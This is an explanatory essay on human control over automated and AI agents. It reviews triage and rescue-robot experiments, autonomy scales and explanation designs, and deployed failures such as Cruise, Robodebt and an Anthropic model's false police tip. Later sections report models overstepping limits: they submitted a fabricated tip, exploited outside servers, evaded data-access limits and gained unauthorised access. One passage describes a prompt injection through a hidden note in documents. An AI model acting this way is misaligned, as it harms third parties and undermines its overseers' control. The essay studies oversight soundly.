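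Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the questionnaire, because they think direct questions about age or marital status don't make people reflect deeply enough to reveal their real values. That is plausible for the rounds in which humans made the decisions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the autonomous agent used the participants' answers in its calculations, however shallow they were, and its average was still −0.14.

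The scoring method is a more likely explanation, because it ignores how ill the patients are. A participant who favours married people presumably doesn't want to give a married person with mild symptoms an intensive care bed, yet the method scores sending that person home as going against the participant's values. A better test would compare pairs of patients who are equally ill and differ in only one social characteristic. Until someone runs such a test, we can conclude almost nothing from the result about whether stating values beforehand gives people moral control.

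### What the abstract adds

In their abstract, Van den Bosch and colleagues write that participants in the advising and divided designs "felt more engaged, were able to exercise more control" and complied better with the guidelines. The data support the claim about compliance. They also give some support to the claim about engagement, since participants liked the autonomous design least and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved in it.

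The phrase about control is true in the sense that participants could do more in the advising and divided designs, which follows from the rules of the experiment. The experiment did not establish that they also felt more in control. Self-rated control did not differ significantly between the conditions, and neither did contentment with the decisions.

The researchers also conclude that their measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between the designs. Moral load, meaning how heavily the moral choices weighed on participants, did differ. It was measured with a separate set of questions and was lowest with the autonomous agent. One of the four statements about moral load concerned feeling responsible for the patients, so this result fits what the seven professionals said in their interviews.

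The designs may still have affected felt control. The test used ratings from only 19 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also didn't ask participants directly whether they felt in control. The four statements participants rated covered keeping an overview, time pressure, and whether the decisions were appropriate and had distributed care well. As the researchers concede, someone who could only watch a competent agent might agree that it had distributed care well.

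If later experiments confirm that lay people feel about as much control when they can't intervene as when they can, that would be more worrying than the professionals' discomfort, because people who don't notice that they have lost control will keep using the system instead of complaining or refusing to use it.

### Delay or loss of override?

Van der Waa and colleagues explain why the professionals did not feel in control in the autonomous design by calling it "a delayed form of control". They write in their abstract that the professionals felt in control when they could quickly notice the consequences, and felt less control and responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. Delay may well have this effect, but neither triage experiment shows it, because the autonomous design differed from the others in several ways at once.

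In moving from the divided design to this one, participants lost their override, the power to cancel or take over a machine's decision before it takes effect. They also stopped making any decisions themselves, and their only remaining influence was a questionnaire they had already answered. Any of these changes could make people feel less in control, and the experiments varied them together.

The professionals' comments fit the override explanation better than the delay explanation. In the divided design, the agent relied on the same questionnaire, so part of their influence was delayed there too, but they still felt some control, which they attributed to being able to reallocate patients. In the autonomous design, they all stressed how uncomfortable it was to be unable to overrule the agent. This is weak evidence, since they also made some of the decisions in the divided design.

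The delay in these experiments was also fairly harmless. It was an action lag between the participants' instructions and the agent's actions, and it lasted for part of a two-hour session. The simulation sped up changes in patients' health and kept a running count of recoveries and deaths, so nobody waited weeks to learn what had happened to a patient, and no deaths went unreported. The results therefore can't show what happens to hospital staff's control when they learn of outcomes late or never.

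Both experiments also left out the human's revision of the values between rounds, which is supposed to make the autonomous design controllable. Participants answered the questionnaire once and supervised the autonomous agent for one round, so they could not change an answer and see the agent behave differently. A person who had done this five times might feel, and have, much more control than someone who had only watched once.

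Researchers could test whether the override or the delay explains the earlier results by letting the agent make every decision in every group. Half the participants could cancel a decision before it took effect, and half could not. Within each half, some participants would state their values immediately before the agent acted on them, and others a day earlier. If participants with an override felt in control and those without one felt powerless, regardless of the interval, the override would explain the earlier results. If the longer interval reduced felt control in both halves, delay would have an effect of its own. The researchers could then vary when participants learn the outcomes, the delay that matters most for correcting mistakes.

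### Evidence from older kinds of automation

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they decide. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents, traces such rankings to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. At the lower levels of such a scale, the machine offers options. Higher up, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the top it acts alone. Later researchers also divided the machine's work into gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor that sounds an alarm and a pump that adjusts a patient's medication are both automated, but only the pump acts on the patient.

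A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on how people are affected when machines do more of a task. As machines did more, people generally performed better and had less work, as long as the machine worked properly. But they were less aware of the situation, and they did worse when the machine failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These problems were most likely when machines chose actions as well as analysing information.

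The triage experiments didn't test this effect, because the agents never broke down and left the humans to manage alone. Their results did fit one part of the older evidence, that some help is better than none. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working with several agents, participants correctly identified more targets when they approved or could veto an agent's choices than when they did everything manually.

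Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested what happens when the machine fails. They asked 204 students to direct simulated air traffic and keep aircraft from getting too close to each other. For half the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft that were at the same altitude and on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software resolved these conflicts itself. In both groups, the software handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six, which the students had to spot and resolve.

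Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took about 12 seconds longer than the other group to deal with the ones it missed. They resolved about as many of these, so they were still noticing them. They also trusted the software more. In air traffic control, a 12-second delay could let two aircraft pass too close, but in a hospital it would rarely make a difference.

However, students were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average, and less likely when their workload or fatigue was above average. Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce their earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down. A supervisor who reports growing trust in a machine may therefore be getting complacent or getting better at predicting when it will fail.

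It is less clear whether the lumberjack effect applies to experienced staff in complicated workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test. In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data from simple tasks can't reliably predict how people will perform in complex systems. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues doesn't settle this, because its participants were students with a few hours' practice.

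The students, like the half-attentive driver, could step in at any moment, but those who had got used to the software acting for them took longer to do so. Giving hospital staff the power to overrule an autonomous agent would probably reduce their discomfort, but the hospital would still have to check that they noticed bad decisions in time.

### Roles for people who use AI agents

Newer scales describe software agents by what is left for the user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five roles for the user.

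| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct the whole job |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approve or reject, and supply things such as passwords |
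| Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

They illustrate the roles with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator decides what to read and asks the agent for summaries. A collaborator might leave the reading to the agent and analyse the data themselves. A consultant tells the agent which topics to explore further. An approver mostly confirms choices the agent has already made, such as the report's format. An observer sends the request and receives a finished report.

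Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision because the same agent, with the same abilities and tools, could work in all five ways. A hospital that bought a more capable triage agent wouldn't have to let it decide alone.

The same role name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, lists one in which a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent is in charge of the work. A contract or policy that mentions "consultant-level autonomy" should therefore specify which scale it uses.

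On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is roughly an operator in the advising triage design and a collaborator in the divided design. In the autonomous design, the human is an observer, but without the off switch that the scale gives observers. The triage experiments therefore did not test the consultant and approver roles, in which the agent leads but the human can still change or stop some of what it does. Testing the approver role would be particularly useful because it would show how people feel when they give up most decisions but keep a veto over the important ones.

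The scale describes what users can do while an agent works, but not when they find out whether the work turned out well, so it leaves out control across missions. Anyone using such a scale to judge control would also have to account for how long users take to learn the outcomes and what share they never learn.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Evaluators first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, they repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it does. The least user involvement that leads to success determines the level. But an agent may need help either because its designers made it ask for permission or because it isn't good at the job. The two kinds of agent could get the same rating, even though only the designers of the first deliberately kept the user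 in control.

As people get used to an agent, they seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and being able to step in. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study of its coding agent Claude Code, writes that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

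That could be a sensible exchange, because approving every step encourages the rubber-stamping that Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. An interruption at least shows that the user was paying attention then. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how often users should have stepped in and didn't, and they are least likely to step in when an agent's mistake has no visible effect until later.

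## Can explaining likely consequences restore control?

People who give a machine its priorities in advance often can't tell what it will do with them, as with the nurse and the builder in the triage simulation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that when the effects of an instruction come late, the agent could explain beforehand what the instruction will lead to, perhaps by simulating its own behaviour. They thought this could help people check whether an instruction would do what they intended and make them feel more in control.

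A hospital could examine the likely consequences of a new discharge rule by running last month's patients through it before adopting it. The manager would see whom the software would have sent home. Predicting what would have happened to those patients is much harder, because it requires a model of how illnesses develop, which has to be built from past outcomes. If the hospital never learned what happened to the people it sent home, its forecasts for discharged patients will be poor, and those are the forecasts the manager most needs. Explaining likely consequences is therefore more promising for delayed effects, which eventually provide outcomes to learn from, than for hidden ones.

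### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose the hospital's software decides to send home a 58-year-old man with a fever. It could explain the decision in several ways.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How often the software was right in similar cases | "Discharge was right in 92 of 100 similar cases." |
| Feature | How much each fact counted | "Mild symptoms counted most in favour of discharge. Age counted against it." |
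| Contrastive | Why the software chose one option over another | "Home rather than the ward, because his breathing is normal." |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision | "If his breathing had been fast, he would have gone to the ward." |
| Consequence | What is likely to happen next | "About 4 in 100 such patients get worse at home within two days." |

Van der Waa and colleagues used confidence, feature and contrastive explanations in their triage agents. A confidence explanation helps people decide whether to trust the software, but somebody must first check which of its past decisions were right. If the hospital counts every patient who doesn't come back as a success, a reported success rate of 92 in 100 will be too high. People can quickly read a feature explanation from a bar chart, and it may expose a bias, such as favouring married patients. But it doesn't explain why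 a feature mattered, and people interpret the same chart differently.

A contrastive explanation can be short because it covers only the difference between two options, but the software must identify which alternative the person has in mind. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) used counterfactual explanations instead because they are easier to produce. To produce one, the software changes one of the person's priorities and works out what it would then have done.

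Only the consequence explanation covers what happens after the decision. The other explanations can help someone notice flaws in the software's reasoning, but a manager could understand that reasoning perfectly and still not know how many patients get worse at home.

### Explanations that people don't read

The seven health professionals in the first triage experiment could read explanations in every round with an agent, but mostly didn't. They felt they were under extreme time pressure. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Another complained about the amount of text, and several suggested pictures. When van der Waa and colleagues asked them afterwards, all seven considered the explanations useful.

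The professionals were most likely to ask for an explanation when they disagreed with the agent. This uses limited time efficiently, but it means they may not question a decision that looks reasonable and later turns out badly.

One professional also ignored the explanations in the advising design because he trusted the agent, which he believed represented other doctors. The designers had intended the explanations partly to prevent such excessive trust, but explanations can't help someone who trusts the agent too much to read them. In the autonomous design, the professionals felt they learned more by watching the agent than by reading its explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that researchers should study the timing and presentation of explanations at least as carefully as their content.

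### A rescue robot that explains its choices

Zhang tested the proposal directly. A part-time firefighter first compared five types of explanation and ranked a combination of consequence and counterfactual explanations highest on four of seven questions. He also said explanations would be more useful during a rescue than after it.

In the experiment, 34 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, each played the leader of a rescue team after a disaster. They first ranked characteristics of victims, such as age, gender and vital signs, and chose which group to prefer for each. A robot then rescued victims according to these priorities, using a lower-ranked characteristic only if the higher ones didn't settle the choice. The participants watched, but couldn't overrule the robot or change their priorities once it had started.

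Half of the participants also saw explanations on the screen. These showed which victim the robot would rescue next, which priority led to that choice, and how a different ranking would have sent it to someone else. Zhang stopped the simulation after each of three rounds to ask participants what was happening, why, and what would happen next.

People with explanations averaged 40 out of 100 on the questions about what would happen next, compared with 26 for people without them. The explanations also raised the average across all the questions from 30 to 41. But they made no measurable difference to how much control people felt they had, which averaged 3.10 out of 5 with explanations and 3.12 without.

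The better predictions don't necessarily show that participants understood the robot better. One of the questions was whom the robot would rescue next, and the explanation contained the answer. Participants also had ten seconds to check the screen before this set of questions, so some may simply have remembered what they had just read. Even with this help, they got most of the questions wrong.

The result for felt control is also less conclusive than it looks. Participants who scored ten points higher on prediction rated their control about 0.17 points higher, on average, on the five-point scale. If the 14-point improvement from explanations raised felt control at the same rate, the increase would be only about 0.23 points, which a comparison of 17 people with 17 others could easily miss. Given how much the answers varied, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.45 points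 to a rise of about 0.4. Zhang's measure was also indirect, since only one of its five statements was about feeling control over the system. The others covered keeping an overview, responsibility, comfort with the decisions, and whether the robot chose as the participant expected.

Participants gave other reasons for the lack of improvement. Four said they had sometimes missed part of the information, which Zhang attributes to time pressure. An earlier version of the task had been so easy that everyone did well, so Zhang had sped up the robot and added victims, which left less time to read. Six felt they weren't involved enough in the task, and one of them complained that they couldn't override the robot's choice of victim. These comments suggest that a better forecast doesn't make up for having no way to act on it.

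One participant who received no explanations did feel in control, because the robot visibly followed the moral priorities they had set. None of the seven triage professionals had felt that stating their values gave them control, so people seem to differ on this.

Of the 17 people who saw explanations, 13 thought these would help them set their priorities next time. Explanations might therefore give people control across missions, even if they can't intervene in the current one. But the experiment ended before anyone could set new priorities, so it didn't test whether they would have chosen better ones.

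### Robots that hand over the hardest decisions

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could act on what they were told. The 72 participants worked with robots to search a simulated burning building with 14 offices and rescue the people inside. The task was based on how the Rotterdam fire brigade works with its firefighting robot.

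Whenever a decision came up, the robot predicted how morally sensitive it was, on a scale from 0 to 6. It kept the less sensitive decisions for itself and gave the rest to the participant, who could always take a decision back or return one to the robot. The researchers had built the prediction formulas by asking 54 people to rate situations that firefighters might face. For the decision whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

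sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building could collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)

If the building could collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source, the sensitivity is

6.47 − (0.05 × 40) = 4.47

The people who rated the situations had also said how comfortable they would be with a robot making each decision. On average, they became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore built one robot that handed decisions to the participant when sensitivity was above 3.5, and another that did so only above 5.0. In the example, the less autonomous robot would ask the participant whether to send in the firefighter, and the more autonomous robot would decide by itself.

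Every participant worked with both robots and saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity, and whether the robot or the participant would decide. One group saw only this information, another also saw how much each feature had added to the predicted sensitivity, and the third also saw possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw descriptions of the likely consequences took more decisions back from the robots than either of the other groups did. With the more autonomous robot, the gap widened for decisions with a sensitivity above 4.1. In the other two groups, the share of decisions people took back stayed about the same regardless of sensitivity, even though their screens also showed the sensitivity scores. The descriptions apparently prompted people to intervene more than the scores did.

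The effect was small overall. The researchers thought a human should make the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous robot had kept, but participants across all three groups took back an average of only 27% of them. The experiment also can't show whether people decided better than the robots would have, because most participants rescued every victim whichever explanations they saw.

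Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), which includes this experiment, interprets the result as people taking on greater moral responsibility. They certainly took on more decisions. When the researchers asked 22 participants about their reasons, five who had seen consequences and four who had seen feature explanations mentioned human control and responsibility. Nobody in the group without extra information did. The interviews therefore suggest that explanations in general bring responsibility to mind, not just explanations of consequences.

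Participants also trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral matters and agreed more with how it divided the decisions. Yet after up to 15 minutes with each robot, only 53% noticed any difference between them, although one had left participants 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people want more involvement. That may be true of those who notice how much they have, but nearly half of the participants did not notice the difference.

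### A score set by the weakest part

Verhagen and colleagues also gave each participant a score for meaningful human control over each robot. They measured five things, converted each to a scale from 0 to 1, and took the lowest:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

The table explains the letters and gives values for an imaginary participant.

| | What it measures | How the researchers measured it | Example |
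|---|---|---|---|
| a | Felt control | Seven statements about matters such as time pressure and keeping an overview | 0.60 |
| b | Awareness of the situation | Quiz | 0.75 |
| c | Understanding of the robot | Quiz | 0.50 |
| d | Handling of the robot | Share of correct choices about whether to intervene | 0.90 |
| e | Understanding of responsibility | Two questions about how responsible the participant and the robot are for bad outcomes | 0.70 |

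This participant's score is 0.50, although their average is 0.69. If practice raised d to 1, the score would still be 0.50. If an explanation raised c to 0.65, the score would rise only to 0.60, because a would then be the lowest.

Taking the minimum assumes that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who understands a robot perfectly but never steps in when they should has little control over it, and an average would hide that. But the method also assumes that 0.5 means the same on every measure, and it is unclear why half marks in a quiz should equal a middling answer to a questionnaire. Someone who guessed every answer in a quiz with four options per question would score about 0.25.

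Using the minimum also magnifies measurement error, because a bad result due to chance on any one measure lowers the whole score, and a lucky result on another can't offset it. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest measure, in 39% of cases. Many of the quiz questions used to measure it asked which victim the robot had found in a particular office, or where it had found a victim. A participant could forget these details and still know exactly when the robot would hand over a decision.

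On average, participants scored 50.6% for control over the less autonomous robot and 46.9% for the more autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant, but how the researchers defined correct handling may explain part of it. With the less autonomous robot, they counted every intervention as a mistake, so a participant who did nothing got full marks for handling. With the more autonomous robot, a participant got full marks only by taking back the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. Handling was the lowest measure in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1% with the less autonomous one.

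Verhagen and colleagues doubt that a different cut-off than 4.2 would have changed their results much. But if they had used 5.0, doing nothing would have earned full marks with both robots, and the difference in scores might have shrunk. The score does reflect the extra vigilance a robot requires from its supervisor when it keeps too many decisions. But the standard for "too many" depends on a survey about comfort, and people can be comfortable with a bad arrangement.

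Explaining consequences didn't significantly change the control score, but because the score is the lowest of several measures, it may have concealed an improvement. Among people who saw consequences, handling was the lowest measure in 4% of cases, compared with 10% for feature explanations and 16% for no extra information. But felt control was the lowest in 24%, compared with about 16% or 17% in the other groups. People who saw consequences seem to have stepped in more appropriately, but felt more hurried because of the extra decisions. If so, their actual control may have improved in one respect while felt control more often limited their score.

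### Does any of this make up for delay?

Zhang's explanations helped people make better predictions but did not make them feel more in control, and nobody could act on the explanations. In the firefighting experiment, explanations led people to act more but did not measurably improve the combined score. Together, the results suggest that explaining consequences is most useful to people who can still change the decision.

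Neither experiment shows that explanations make up for delay, because neither varied the delay. All of Zhang's participants gave their instructions in advance, and all of Verhagen's could intervene immediately. To test this, researchers would have to compare immediate and delayed effects, each with and without explanations, and see whether explanations help more when the effects are delayed.

The experiments also tested different kinds of forecast. Zhang's robot predicted its own next move, which it could do perfectly because it followed a fixed rule. The firefighting robots displayed what might happen to people and the building, but the researchers had written these consequences by hand before the study. They could do so reliably because they had built the simulation. They knew, for example, that if a robot put out a fire before evacuating an office, iron might fall from the roof and block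 the exit. A robot in a real fire would have to predict this itself, and hospital software would have to predict how patients would be doing a week later.

### Showing what an approval would do

Some consequences follow from what a system has already done, so they don't need predicting. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a software agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. A malicious note hidden among the documents causes the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that sending the report would break the user's instruction.

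Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
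| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Comparing the last two screens isolates the effect of stating the consequence, and the evidence for that effect is weak. With only 20 people per screen, the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was about 8 percentage points lower with the statement, with a 95% interval from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. The statement cut the typical decision time from 39 seconds to 33. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

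Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands. The tasks differed in many ways, but the volunteers knew that reviewing was their whole job, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. They were probably much more alert than someone trying to finish their own work. A consequence statement may also help less once people have seen hundreds that describe harmless consequences.

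People do seem to want this kind of information. *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026) tested which designs business users prefer and found that an agent's transparency influenced their preferences the most and the ability to pause it the least. That ranking is a poor guide to what gives people control. The triage professionals valued explanations they had hardly read, while Zhang's participants, who could not intervene, missed being able to. The same caution applies to *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), which asked people after a series of games whether their AI advisers should also have shown their confidence, their reasons or the steps they were looking ahead. Their answers show what people would like to see, but an experiment would still have to test whether they use it.

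Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong consequence statement could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent, so their screen links each statement to the recorded events behind it and shows where evidence is missing. Every statement in their study was correct, and they propose testing next whether people notice false or incomplete ones. A careful reviewer can check a statement about a file against the log before approving. A doctor who reads that 4 in 100 patients will get worse at home has no such record, and can check the forecast only by following up the patients.

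## What happened when deployed systems hid or postponed their effects?

Researchers know every outcome of an experiment because they wrote the simulation, but people may learn what a deployed system did only from a court case, an inquiry or a search of old records. Official and company reports are detailed enough to show who knew what, and when, in three failures: a robotaxi dragged a woman along a street, a welfare scheme demanded money people didn't owe, and a language model sent police a false tip about a murder.

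### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. After a brief stop, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles an hour.

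Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision, which is usually sensible, but not when a person is under the car. The woman's lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, but the software didn't track them as part of a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would have checked before driving on.

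No human took part in the decision to pull over. The car alerted Cruise's remote assistance centre, but everything happened too fast for anyone there to step in. The first video the centre received ended before the dragging began. The staff responsible for the car could not see where the woman was, although bystanders and the firefighters who freed her could.

According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before the company met city, state and federal officials. At those meetings, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video over a faltering internet connection. They had decided to rely on the video to show what happened, and didn't mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of what it told journalists. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The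 department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, supervisors could watch ordinary trips for years without seeing the fault, so someone had to consider beforehand what the car would do with a person underneath it.

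Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence didn't establish that staff had meant to deceive anyone. That last conclusion looks generous now, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

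### Who helps a robotaxi in 2026?

Robotaxi companies still rely on remote staff. Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, has remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars and can suggest a path, but the software keeps driving. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In 2023 Cruise said it had about one for every 15 to 20 cars.

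Fewer assistants per car may only mean that the cars need less help. How problems reach an assistant matters more for control. If assistants mostly see situations the software flags as difficult, they won't see the ones it has confidently misread. The Cruise software did report a collision, but it had already selected the wrong response.

The assistant can also be wrong. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus in January 2026 and sent an assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant incorrectly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The human in the loop had real authority over the outcome but could see the scene only through the car's cameras.

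### Debts made by averaging

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed back welfare payments using a method that became known as Robodebt. The software, which used no artificial intelligence, compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income people reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence to explain why, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

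Suppose a student is out of work from July to December, and correctly reports no income while receiving benefits. From January to June she earns $1,000 a fortnight and receives no benefits. Her income for the year is $13,000, which averages out at $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $500 in each fortnight she received benefits. Unless she can find her old payslips, the government will say she owes it money.

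Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by contacting employers. The automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients now had to prove the software wrong. For each month a fault went uncorrected, about 87,000 more letters went out, compared with about 1,700 cases a month under the old process.

Ministers and senior officials chose the method and had the power to stop it. The people who received the debts were best placed to see its effects, and many could tell at once that something was wrong. Some never got the first letter because the agency had an old address for them, and they heard about the debt later from a collector. Early letters also left out the phone number of the team that handled these cases, so even people who spotted an error had trouble reporting it.

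Complaints still got through, and by January 2017 the scheme was national news. That year Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases inside the agency, wrote to its most senior official about what she was seeing. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and he later ruled the same way in other cases. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions. The government didn't appeal, so Carney's rulings stayed private, and the agency kept averaging everyone else's income.

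A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, and that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention that new legislation was needed. It also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised.

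News of the harm would have taken some time to reach the people in charge of Robodebt anyway, but it took far longer because officials held it back or chose not to ask. The scheme's finances probably made this worse. The government had counted on the savings in its budget, and a debt that someone paid out of fear or confusion looked the same in the accounts as one they really owed. Anyone who judged the scheme by the money coming in would have thought it was working.

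In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a supposed debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. In 2024 the public service's regulator found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

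Repayment came years late and could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

### A tip that nobody read

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, used a Philadelphia police website to submit a tip about an unsolved murder that appeared to come from a member of the public. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one of those pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields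 empty.

Nobody approved the model's false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia before it was submitted. Anthropic had told the model beforehand never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A person filling in the form would probably have realised that sample text didn't belong in a murder inquiry. The usual weakness of control exercised in advance is that people have to foresee the situation, and those who wrote the instructions didn't. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change with further analysis. The model's intent matters for judging the model,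 but it would have mattered much less to a detective following up the tip.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The filter prevented harm, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to complain about it. Even if a detective had read the tip and found it to be false, nothing on the form pointed to Anthropic. The effect was therefore hidden from the company unless somebody searched the records of what its models had done.

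Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, nine days later. Anthropic's report gives 8 October, when the company says it had finished its technical review. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so faster reporting could have informed the police at most nine days sooner.

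The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases where models exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around limits on data access, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it has notified each agency involved. The disclosure prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

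### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic reported a longer delay in 2026 than the one involving the false tip. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

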